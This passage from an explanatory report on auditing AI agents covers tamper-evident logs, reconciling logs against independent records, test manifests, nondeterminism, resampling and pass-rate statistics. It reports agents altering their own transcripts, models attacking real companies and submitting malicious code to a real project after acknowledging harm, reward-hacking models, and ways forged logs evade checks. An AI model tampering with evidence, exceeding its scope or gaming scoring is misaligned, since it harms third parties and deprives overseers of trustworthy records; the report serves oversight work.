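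Outside checkpoints also stop an operator from showing different logs to different people. The clinic could prepare one valid chain for the regulator and another for the specialist, and each would pass verification on its own, but the two readers would discover the difference by comparing checkpoints. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026), a design for certificates in mobile networks, uses outside parties who sign a new checkpoint only after confirming that it extends the previous one.

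Certificate Transparency also gives people who submit entries a receipt, in the form of a timestamp signed by the log. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen this timestamp can later demand proof that the entry is in the log. If the log can't supply the proof, that is evidence that the log has malfunctioned or its operator has cheated. The clinic could give its doctors similar receipts for their approvals, so that a doctor could prove an approval had existed even if the clinic lost it.

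An operator can still delete entries made since the last checkpoint. In the logs that Shaw exported, up to several hundred events at a time had no checkpoint yet. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries exposed, but they use more resources and let the holder learn more about when the agent is active. A checkpoint also proves only that the entries existed by a certain time, so the clinic could invent an approval at 10:04 and include it in the checkpoint at 10:05.

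The next table compares these protections. The last column covers the case where every relevant action also passes through a second system that keeps its own log.

| What someone did | Hash chain alone | Signed entries | Checkpoint held by another party | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited an entry | Detected, unless the editor recalculated the later hashes | Detected, unless the editor had the key | Detected, if the entry is older than the checkpoint | Detected, if both records contain the edited detail |
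| Reordered entries | Detected, unless the editor recalculated the hashes | Detected only if the signature covers the entry's position | Detected, if the entries are older than the checkpoint | Detected, if both records have reliable times |
| Cut off the newest entries | Missed | Missed | Detected for entries older than the checkpoint | Detected |
| Never wrote an entry | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
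| Signed a false entry | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the second system would have seen the real event |

### Logs that are wrong from the start

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the cases in the last two rows in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and made the harness falsify the log in 28 runs. In half the runs, it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

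Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the message and prompts the model to send a single call, but it doesn't save the model's message or the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, using the software as released. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

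Careful reading doesn't reliably catch altered logs either. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs and mixed them with the originals. The AI reader that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. A competent forgery looks like an ordinary log, and a reader has nothing to compare it with.

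### Why a claim needs a second record

Zhao sets two conditions for supporting a claim such as "every email the agent sent in March followed the policy". The first, coverage, requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, usually an independent record of every relevant action. The second requires the auditor to establish completeness separately from integrity.

The proof works like Zhao's argument about approvals. In any history of March where the claim is true, adding one email that breaks the policy but appears in neither the agent's log nor any independent record would make the claim false without changing the auditor's records. A sound rule therefore can't return "supported" for either history.

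Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change the result, because they protect only the entries that the operator submits, and the operator never submitted this one.

The proof is valid, but it applies only if an unrecorded email was possible. An operator can prevent that by closing every route except one that a separate system logs. Dai and colleagues did this in 84 of their runs, where a logging proxy was the only way out of the sandbox, and no other outside connection succeeded. The proof is therefore a good reason to build a gateway that the agent can't bypass. Zhao presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway's log doesn't record an email that went around it.

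Zhao also assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. Real software can do both, as the aider test showed. If the agent's log may also contain invented actions, a claim that rests on it alone deserves even less trust. Some findings of guilt become weaker too. In Zhao's example of the unapproved email, the agent's own entry helps to establish that the agent sent it, but someone else could have planted that entry.

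The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the second system is accurate and outside the operator's control. In a small clinic, one administrator may have the passwords to both the agent and the mail gateway, in which case the two logs are not independent evidence.

### Matching two logs in both directions

Suppose the clinic compares one morning's emails in the agent's log with those in the mail gateway's log. Each log lists every email's recipient and a hash of its text. The hashes are shortened here.

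| Email | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr Lee, 3c9 | Dr Lee, 3c9 | Match |
| 2 | Laboratory, 81f | Laboratory, 77a | The texts differ |
| 3 | Dr Ortiz, 5be | No entry | Logged but not delivered |
| 4 | No entry | Insurer, e14 | Delivered but not logged |

Both logs have three entries, so comparing the totals would reveal nothing. The auditor looks for each of the gateway's deliveries in the agent's log and finds that email 4 is missing. The auditor then looks for each of the agent's entries in the gateway's log and finds that email 3 never went out. Either check also reveals the mismatch in email 2, if the auditor compares the hashes as well as the recipients.

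None of these findings proves misconduct yet. The gateway may have added a standard footer to email 2, which would change its hash. Delivery of email 3 may have failed, and a staff member may have sent email 4 from the same account. The auditor can now investigate these three emails by asking for records such as the delivery error for email 3 and the login used to send email 4.

When a log is compared with a separate record, harmless differences can obscure real alterations unless someone lists the harmless kinds in advance. Dai and colleagues compared harnesses' logs with a ledger their sandbox kept of messages to and from the model, programs started and files changed. Their original rules raised false alarms on 37 of 115 unaltered logs, and on only one after they had seen those logs and added more exceptions. They then froze the rules before new runs with a different model, and caught 64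 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The result from the new runs is much stronger evidence, because nobody could fit the rules to those logs.

They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A one-line repair, which let each genuine sentence count only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. An auditor using this method should expect to repair it again as people learn how it works.

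Where the second record is made also matters. In another experiment, software changed a failed test's result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log. The log and the messages to the model then contained the same false result, so comparing them did not reveal the change. The ledger's record of the programs themselves revealed it in all 11 runs with a failure to hide.

### Counting what should be there

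Sometimes no second system records the same action, but the clinic still knows how many entries to expect. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, measures coverage as:

C = M / N(expected)

N(expected) is the number of events that the rules require, and M is the number of those that have at least one validated entry. If doctors gave the agent 40 requests on Monday and the log has a valid chart lookup for 38 of them, C = 38/40 = 0.95. N(expected) has to come from a source outside the log, such as the clinic's appointment software. If the clinic counted the lookups in the log instead, it would get 38/38 = 1 and overlook the two that are missing. Even a true score of 1 can't rule out an extra lookup that nobody requested.

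A vendor could run 260 tests, discard the 60 worst and put the other 200 in a valid hash chain. To detect this, a buyer needs an outside count of the runs, such as the model provider's usage records or a list of run numbers that the vendor handed over before testing began.

Brömme also recommends stating what each piece of evidence is supposed to show. The statement should name the event, the property being claimed, the mechanism that supports the claim, the assumptions, the limits and the threat addressed. For the doctor's approval, a signed entry with an outside checkpoint can show that the approval record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. This assumes that the doctor's key was safe, and it doesn't show that the doctor had the authority to approve the email. Brömme has not tested this conceptual model on a working system, but it would make it harder for a vendor to present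 proof of one property as proof of another.

### Keeping the agent away from the evidence

An agent must not be able to write to the evidence that others will use to judge it. In the OpenAI case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. Even this low rate is a problem, because a single changed line can decide a dispute and an investigator can't know beforehand which passages are false.

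The agent can still keep its own log, which helps explain what it was trying to do, but the evidence should come from elsewhere. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) applies this principle to testing. Its framework collects evidence through channels the agents can't manipulate, instead of from their own reports. In the clinic, the record server and the mail gateway should send their logs to storage that the agent has no password for, on a machine its tools can't reach.

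The people and programs that check the evidence also need some independence from the system they check. Brömme warns that evidence is weaker when the same party controls the agent, its logs, the signing keys and the audit. If another AI agent does the auditing, someone has to check its report too. Brömme suggests separate keys, a separate way of collecting evidence and regular human checks of a sample of findings, but concedes that a second layer of checking may only move the problem to that layer. A small clinic could start by giving an outside auditor read-only access to the gateway's log.

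### What this costs

**Storage** roughly doubles at best. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. It actually took 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The clinic can use much less space by storing only patient codes, recipients and hashes in the second record, but it then can't recover a missing text from that record.

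The agent runs more slowly if it has to wait for each log entry to reach the disk. In Shaw's tests, saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays. A clinic would hardly need more than that, though the tests ran on one laptop and the figures may not apply elsewhere. Reliability is a bigger concern, because a gate that blocks any action it can't record also stops the agent whenever the database fails. Shaw's system can instead let a call run and save a note that it ran without a decision. The clinic might accept that for looking up an urgent result, but not for sending an email outside the clinic.

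**Keys** need someone to protect, replace and revoke them. A thief with the signing key can produce false entries that pass every check, and the auditor may not know when the theft happened. Outside checkpoints limit the damage because the thief can't change entries that an earlier checkpoint covers. Splitting a key among several people makes theft harder, but only if those people are independent.

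**Reliance on whoever runs the log** is the hardest problem to remove. Dai and colleagues had to assume that the operator of their sandbox was honest, so they checked its ledger against records the operator didn't control. They obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check is cheap and strong for a clinic that buys access to someone else's model. It is much weaker when a developer tests its own model, because the provider and the operator are then the same company. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several outside logs and comparing them, so that no single log has to be trustworthy. Each additional log costs money and lets another organisation see when the agent is active, so it makes sense to reserve this for actions that could do serious harm.

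## Making a test repeatable

An auditor with a complete and unaltered log can see what the clinic's agent did in one run. Someone has to run the test again to find out whether the agent would confuse the same two patients again, and the log alone doesn't contain enough information to do that. The original tester has to publish everything else that could change the result, or place it in escrow with a third party that releases it only under agreed conditions.

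### A sample manifest

A manifest lists the artifacts of one test and identifies the exact version of each. Suppose the vendor has tested its agent on 200 invented requests, each to look up a patient's kidney results and email a summary to a specialist. Its manifest might look like this:

| Item | Sample entry | Where to keep it | How a loose entry changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's dated version number | Number public; the model itself with the provider | A newer version under the same name behaves differently |
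| Serving | Chip type, software versions, numerical precision | Public | Rounding differs, and the model picks another word |
| Harness | Release 3.2, with its rules for retries and for summarising long runs | Escrow | A harness that retries failed lookups rescues runs that would otherwise fail |
| System instructions | Full text, including "email only addresses on the referral list" | Escrow | Without that line, the agent may use an address it finds in a chart |
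| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and inputs of six tools | Public | A search by surname allows mix-ups that a search by patient number mostly prevents |
| Environment image | Copies of the record and mail servers, network rules, a clock set to 2 March 2026 | Escrow | With the wrong date, last week's results look a year old |
| Data snapshot | 500 invented patients, including 12 pairs with the same name | Escrow | Without the shared names, the agent has fewer people to confuse |
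| Tasks | The 200 requests | Escrow | A model that saw them in training may recall the answers |
| Budget | 30 minutes, 60 tool calls and 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per run | Public | A low limit ends runs before the agent sends anything, right or wrong |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 (no deliberate randomness), five runs per request | Public | More randomness produces more varied tool calls |
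| Scorer | Script version 5, plus the grading model and its prompt | Escrow until the test is over | A script that only checks for a sent email passes the mix-up |
| Run list | All 1,000 runs, with transcripts, aborted runs and known faults | List public, transcripts in escrow | Leaving out failed runs raises the score |

A hash beside each file would let a second tester confirm that the files in escrow are the ones the vendor used.

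A model's name is rarely precise enough to make a test repeatable. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier checkpoint. Chance could explain that gap with so few attempts, but the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had. A test report that gave only the name "Claude Mythos Preview" could refer to either checkpoint.

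Limits on an agent's computing effort or number of actions also have a large effect on test results. AISI found that raising the computing limit changes an agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to be progressing. In a safety test, a low limit can make the agent look safer than it is, because a shorter run leaves less time for things to go wrong. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely from the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found and attacked the real company. A limit of 1,000 actions would have ended the run before the attack.

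How the harness summarises earlier text matters in runs of this length. When the text of a run outgrows what the model can read at once, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of its answers just before the second compaction acknowledged that they might, but about 40% did just after it. The answers didn't reliably predict the model's actions, but a second tester who used a different summarising rule would be testing an agent with a different account of its situation.

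### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, usually by drawing at random from the likely candidates. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one, so the same input should produce the same output, but in practice the output often varies because of rounding.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers keep only a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model computes its score for each candidate token from an enormous number of such sums, so a different order can reverse the ranking of two candidates that were almost tied.

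*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the order changes mainly because of other people's traffic. A server handles several users' requests together, in a batch, and its software divides up the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The clinic's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. This happens on servers with graphics chips and on those with other kinds of chip. A common explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results as they finish. That is mostly wrong, since the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

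To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". The responses diverged further after that, and the most common full 1,000-token answer appeared only 78 times.

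In a chatbot, a split like this one changes the wording, but an agent's words can also become the input to a tool. Suppose the clinic's agent searches for "Ortiz, Maria" in one run and "Ortiz, M." in the next. The second search returns two patients, the agent opens Miguel's chart, and every later step concerns the wrong person. Long runs make such splits more likely. If one token in 10,000 flips on average, and the flips are independent, a run of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one flip. Most flips will be harmless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

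Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This meant rewriting matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales numbers) and attention (which relates each token to earlier ones). Attention was the hardest, because the usual software splits a long text into as many pieces as it needs to use the chip fully. The new version fixes the size of the pieces, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

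The repeatable software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. A better attention routine cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard software took. Thinking Machines hadn't tried hard to optimise the code, so the slowdown could probably be reduced further. The extra computing cost seems affordable for a safety test of a few thousand runs, but it would be large for a provider with millions of customers, few of whom have asked for repeatable answers.

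Adding numbers in a fixed order can still give different results on a different chip or software version, so the manifest records both. Higher numerical precision makes results more consistent across machines because smaller rounding errors reverse fewer near-ties, but it takes more memory and time and doesn't remove the errors. Only the server's operator can make either change, so a clinic that buys access to a hosted model has to ask the provider.

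Exact repeatability is most useful for finding causes. If the vendor changes one instruction and the output changes, noise can't be the explanation. But people can easily overrate it as evidence of safety. An agent that gives the same correct output 1,000 times has passed only one test case, and it might fail if the doctor adds a comma to the request.

### What no setting can fix

Testers don't control all the conditions of a test. Providers retire old models, and may update a hosted model while keeping its name. A version number helps only while the provider still runs that version. While Anthropic's two most advanced models were off the market in June 2026, a customer could not have repeated a test on either. Under the EU Code's ten-year rule, an auditor could have a good description of a test but be unable to repeat it because the model no longer runs anywhere.

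A buyer can ask the provider to keep the tested version available for as long as the test report serves as evidence, or to deposit a copy with an escrow agent that can run it. Providers have good reasons to resist, because old models occupy expensive hardware and a stolen copy of a leading model would be dangerous. A cheaper arrangement is to keep the model in storage and restore it only for a formal dispute. If the model becomes permanently unavailable, evaluators can still replay the transcripts, but any new run tests a different agent.

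Live websites can't be kept in a fixed state. Nobody could recreate the hour that Mythos 5's malicious package spent on the public software registry, and nobody should try to.

Earlier runs can also alter the conditions for later ones. In one of the four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident, the model deleted a user account and found others with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. The four runs did not all start from the same state. In a sandbox, the tester can avoid this by restoring the environment image before every run.

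### Recorded tool responses

A tester can rerun a test without live systems by recording the original run. During that run, the harness saves every tool call and its response. In a rerun, the harness looks up each call in the recording and returns the saved response, so the agent sees the same data.

This works until the agent asks for something new. If the first run searched for "Ortiz, Maria" and the rerun searches for "Ortiz, M.", the recording has no answer. The harness then has three options:

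- It can return an error. This is honest, but the agent may react to the error in ways it wouldn't have reacted to the real response.
- It can pass the call to the live system, which brings back both the changing data and the danger.
- It can have another AI model invent a plausible response. The run can go on, but from then on the agent is working in a partly fictional world.

The tester could also match calls loosely and treat both searches as the same request, but that would hide the difference that caused the mix-up.

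Recordings also handle changes poorly. Suppose the agent orders a blood test and then reopens the chart to check the order. A recording from a run without that order will show the old chart, and the agent may order the test twice. A copy of the real software, restored from the environment image, carries out the order and shows the updated chart. Recordings work best for tools that only read data, and a copy is better for tools that write it. When an agent needs only documents, a fixed collection is simpler than either. NIST uses one in its open-source testbed for checking citations, and a second tester can copy the collection exactly.

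Whichever method testers choose, they should record the step at which the rerun diverged from the recording and the source of each later response. Results from before that step can be compared fairly with the original run, but later results also depend on the substitute responses.

### Restarting a run with one thing changed

Resampling lets an investigator study one bad decision without rerunning a long test from the beginning, which is slow because most reruns may never reach that decision. The investigator cuts the transcript just before the decision and has the model continue from there many times. The investigator then changes one thing in the text, repeats the process and compares how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic used this method for its experiments on what Mythos 5 believed. Resampling also changed its understanding of the two other incidents it studied in depth.

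The most reassuring fact about the internal research model in July was that it had stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic restarted it from that moment and allowed up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of the continuations, so the original outcome may have been luck. Recognising a real company does seem to have been why it stopped, since the rate fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one. The rate rose to 100% when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the environment was real. In longer continuations, the model would probably have stopped eventually if each step gave it a fresh chance to do so, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent.

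Anthropic also tried new instructions that let this model end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When restarted from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. When restarted from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The system instructions in a manifest can evidently determine whether an incident happens.

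Anthropic compared how Opus 4.7 responded to clues that the company was real and to the clues about authorisation that had restrained it earlier. In unmodified continuations, the model engaged with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a years-old business barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

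The UK institute did the same with the worst run from its own July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the run just before the model submitted the code. They compacted the transcript into a summary, as the original harness would have done, then edited the summary to suggest or state that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The model could then continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the tool responses. In separate copies of the run, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

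After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Three attacks after a plain prohibition are hard to dismiss, although testers would normally put such a limit in the instructions, where it might carry more weight.

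Six of the seven models in these replays frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what models said and what they did in just three models. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain its restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. The method may therefore become less useful as models get better at spotting invented responses.

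### Replicating an incident from the start

If a model is restarted from a transcript in which the first 60 actions are reckless, its next action may be reckless just to stay consistent with them. This matters most when investigators put a newer model into an older model's transcript to see whether the newer model behaves better. Anthropic therefore also built simulations in which each model starts without an earlier transcript. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model took the harmful action. Figures in the first two rows are approximate.

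| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, restarted in the Mythos 5 transcript | 77% | 0% | 15% |
| One turn, restarted in the internal research model's transcript | 62% | Nearly 100% | 25% |
| Full simulation of a faulty hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Full simulation of coding tasks that can't be done inside the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

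The first row alone makes Opus 5 look safe, while the second alone makes it look worse than the model it replaced. In the full hacking exercise, Opus 5 does about as well as Mythos 5.1. Testing from a single restart point shows much about how the model behaves at that moment but little about how it behaves in general. The improvement from roughly 80% to 30% is better evidence because it comes from complete runs, though an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour throughout.

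Anthropic also ran the same scenario on a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, so the test can detect the behaviour in at least one model. Without this check, the zeros in the last row could have meant that the simulation was too obvious or too hard.

Outsiders can't yet rerun most of this. Anthropic has released a public version of its simulation software, Petri, but the internal version can do more, and Anthropic says the results depend on details of the automated auditor. Someone who builds the same scenario in Petri is replicating the test and should expect different percentages. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read the run, but an independent team would need a version of the model without safety classifiers to restart it. When Anthropic ran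 the classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the incident transcripts, all the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens.

### Faults belong in the record

Faults in a test environment can change the result as much as the model does. The internal research model looked for a new target only after the environment automatically shut down the old one, which had a 24-hour limit. Cyber Daily reports that the seemingly unsolvable tasks in AISI's July tests pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. A second tester who unknowingly fixed these faults might see no incident and conclude that the first report was wrong.

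AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the agents more initial access than intended. It had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders.

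The setup error doesn't invalidate the result. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, then access alone was not enough to win. But the test shows only that these models can take over a hardened network from a better starting position than planned. If AISI had not disclosed the error, another laboratory might have rebuilt the network correctly, recorded a lower success rate, and attributed the difference to the model or the harness.

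For a fault like this, the record should state what went wrong, which runs it affected, when someone noticed, and whether the agent used it. Reruns with the fault repaired are the most convincing addition. The record should also include faults that look irrelevant. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's result could defensibly be reported as 11 out of 11 or 11 out of 12, and a reader who knows about the lost run can choose between them.

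### Publishing the tasks or keeping them secret

Other people can rerun a test only if they have its tasks. But published tasks end up in the web text that developers use to train models, so a later model may pass because it has seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may account for part of the gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

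Keeping tasks secret also causes problems. Outsiders can't point out that a hidden task is impossible or that its answer is wrong, so errors go uncorrected for longer. A vendor could also swap its secret tasks after seeing the results, but it can rule this out by publishing a hash of the sealed tasks before the test. When the model is hosted, the tasks are never fully secret, because every run sends them to the provider's servers. The tester therefore needs the provider's written promise not to train on them.

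A sensible approach is to publish the harness, the scoring rules and a few sample tasks, and keep the remaining tasks in escrow until the tester retires them. AISI already publishes much of its evaluation tooling. It released its testing framework, Inspect, in 2024, and announced in June 2026 that it was also opening up parts of the research software behind its evaluations.

The clinic's vendor has an easier option because its patients are invented. It can publish the program that generates them and keep only the seed private, which is the number that determines which patients the program produces. If the vendor shares the seed with a second tester, that tester can rebuild the original 500 patients and rerun the test. Anyone else can use a different seed to generate 500 new patients that no model has seen, with the same number of shared names.

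## What repeated runs can and cannot show

With a complete manifest, the clinic's vendor can run its test repeatedly, but the results won't all agree. The vendor has to decide what to report, and the clinic has to decide how much the results show about requests that weren't in the test. They have little settled practice to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance that also covers agents, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks used any statistical test.

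### Error bars on a pass rate

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one such set to the next. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 80% plus or minus about 8 points. If many testers calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of tasks beside every score. Evaluators should also label whether an error bar shows one standard error or a 95% interval, since the second is almost twice as wide.

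The formula understates the uncertainty in small tests, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using it below a few hundred data points. It even gives a standard error of zero for an agent that passes 100 of 100 tasks. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, avoids this problem. For 80 passes in 100, it runs from 71% to 87%.

Scores vary between runs even on a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, running each ten times on 500 programming tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points reported from a single run may be luck. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, and it cut one model's average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. If a vendor tests at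 temperature 0 but sells the agent at another setting, the score does not measure how the agent performs as sold.

A difference within the error bars can still be real, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. The tests were too imprecise to show whether the drop was real, but more runs on more scenarios might have shown it.

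### Repeats are not new tasks

The vendor ran each of its 200 requests five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. If 900 passed, the formula with n = 1,000 gives 90% plus or minus 1.9 points. But five runs of one request share the same patient and wording, and tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all five always agree, the vendor has only 200 separate results and the interval is plus or minus 4.2 points. To get the right figure, the vendor should average the five runs of each request and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

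Each extra run of the same tasks reduces the error less than the one before. Miller gives an example where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks, from 0 to 100%. Running every task twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, which would make the error bar about 42% narrower. Reducing the error beyond that limit requires more tasks.

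NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes two measures. "Benchmark accuracy" is the success rate on the exact tasks in the test, and enough repeated runs can determine it to any desired precision. "Generalized accuracy" is the success rate on the wider population of similar tasks. The clinic needs to know generalized accuracy because its doctors' requests will differ from the vendor's 200.

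Different tasks can also depend on one another. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The vendor's requests about patients who share a name probably form similar clusters. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which divides a fixed pool of task families in several ways, warns that the spread of results doesn't measure uncertainty about new families and adds intervals calculated by family.

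### Once in k tries, or every time

An average also hides whether the agent can be relied on. Researchers use "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" for the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, independently each time, the figures for eight attempts are:

- at least once: 1 − 0.1⁸, or more than 99.99%
- every time: 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

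A programmer who can check each attempt and keep the best may care only about the first figure. The clinic needs the second because it can't unsend a bad email, even if a later attempt is better.

An agent with the same 90% average might instead always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest. It would then complete 90% of tasks in all eight attempts. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested succeeded on 63.5% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed about 10% of them in all five attempts, but it completed 49.1%. The vendor should therefore publish the results for each task, so the clinic can see whether failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request that it could keep away from the agent.

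Testers estimate pass^k for a task by running it repeatedly and calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If nine of ten runs succeed, half of all groups of five avoid the one failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%.

Newer models are only modestly more consistent across repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released over 24 months, with five runs per task, and found that agents often fail on repeat attempts at tasks they can solve. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

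The relevant measure for harmful behaviour is the chance of at least one failure, because users can ask again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once at temperature 0. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request at a higher temperature.

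### No failures in 3,000 runs

Suppose the agent never confuses two patients in n independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n runs.

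| Clean independent runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows at a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If each test run represents one action, 3,000 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.1%. For a provider whose agents take a million actions a day, that would mean about 1,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, but the test can't show whether it is. The same test is more reassuring for a clinic that sends 50 emails a day, since a 0.1% rate would mean one bad email every 20 days. Neither the provider nor the clinic can rule out a failure altogether by adding runs, because that takes a technical barrier or a proof.

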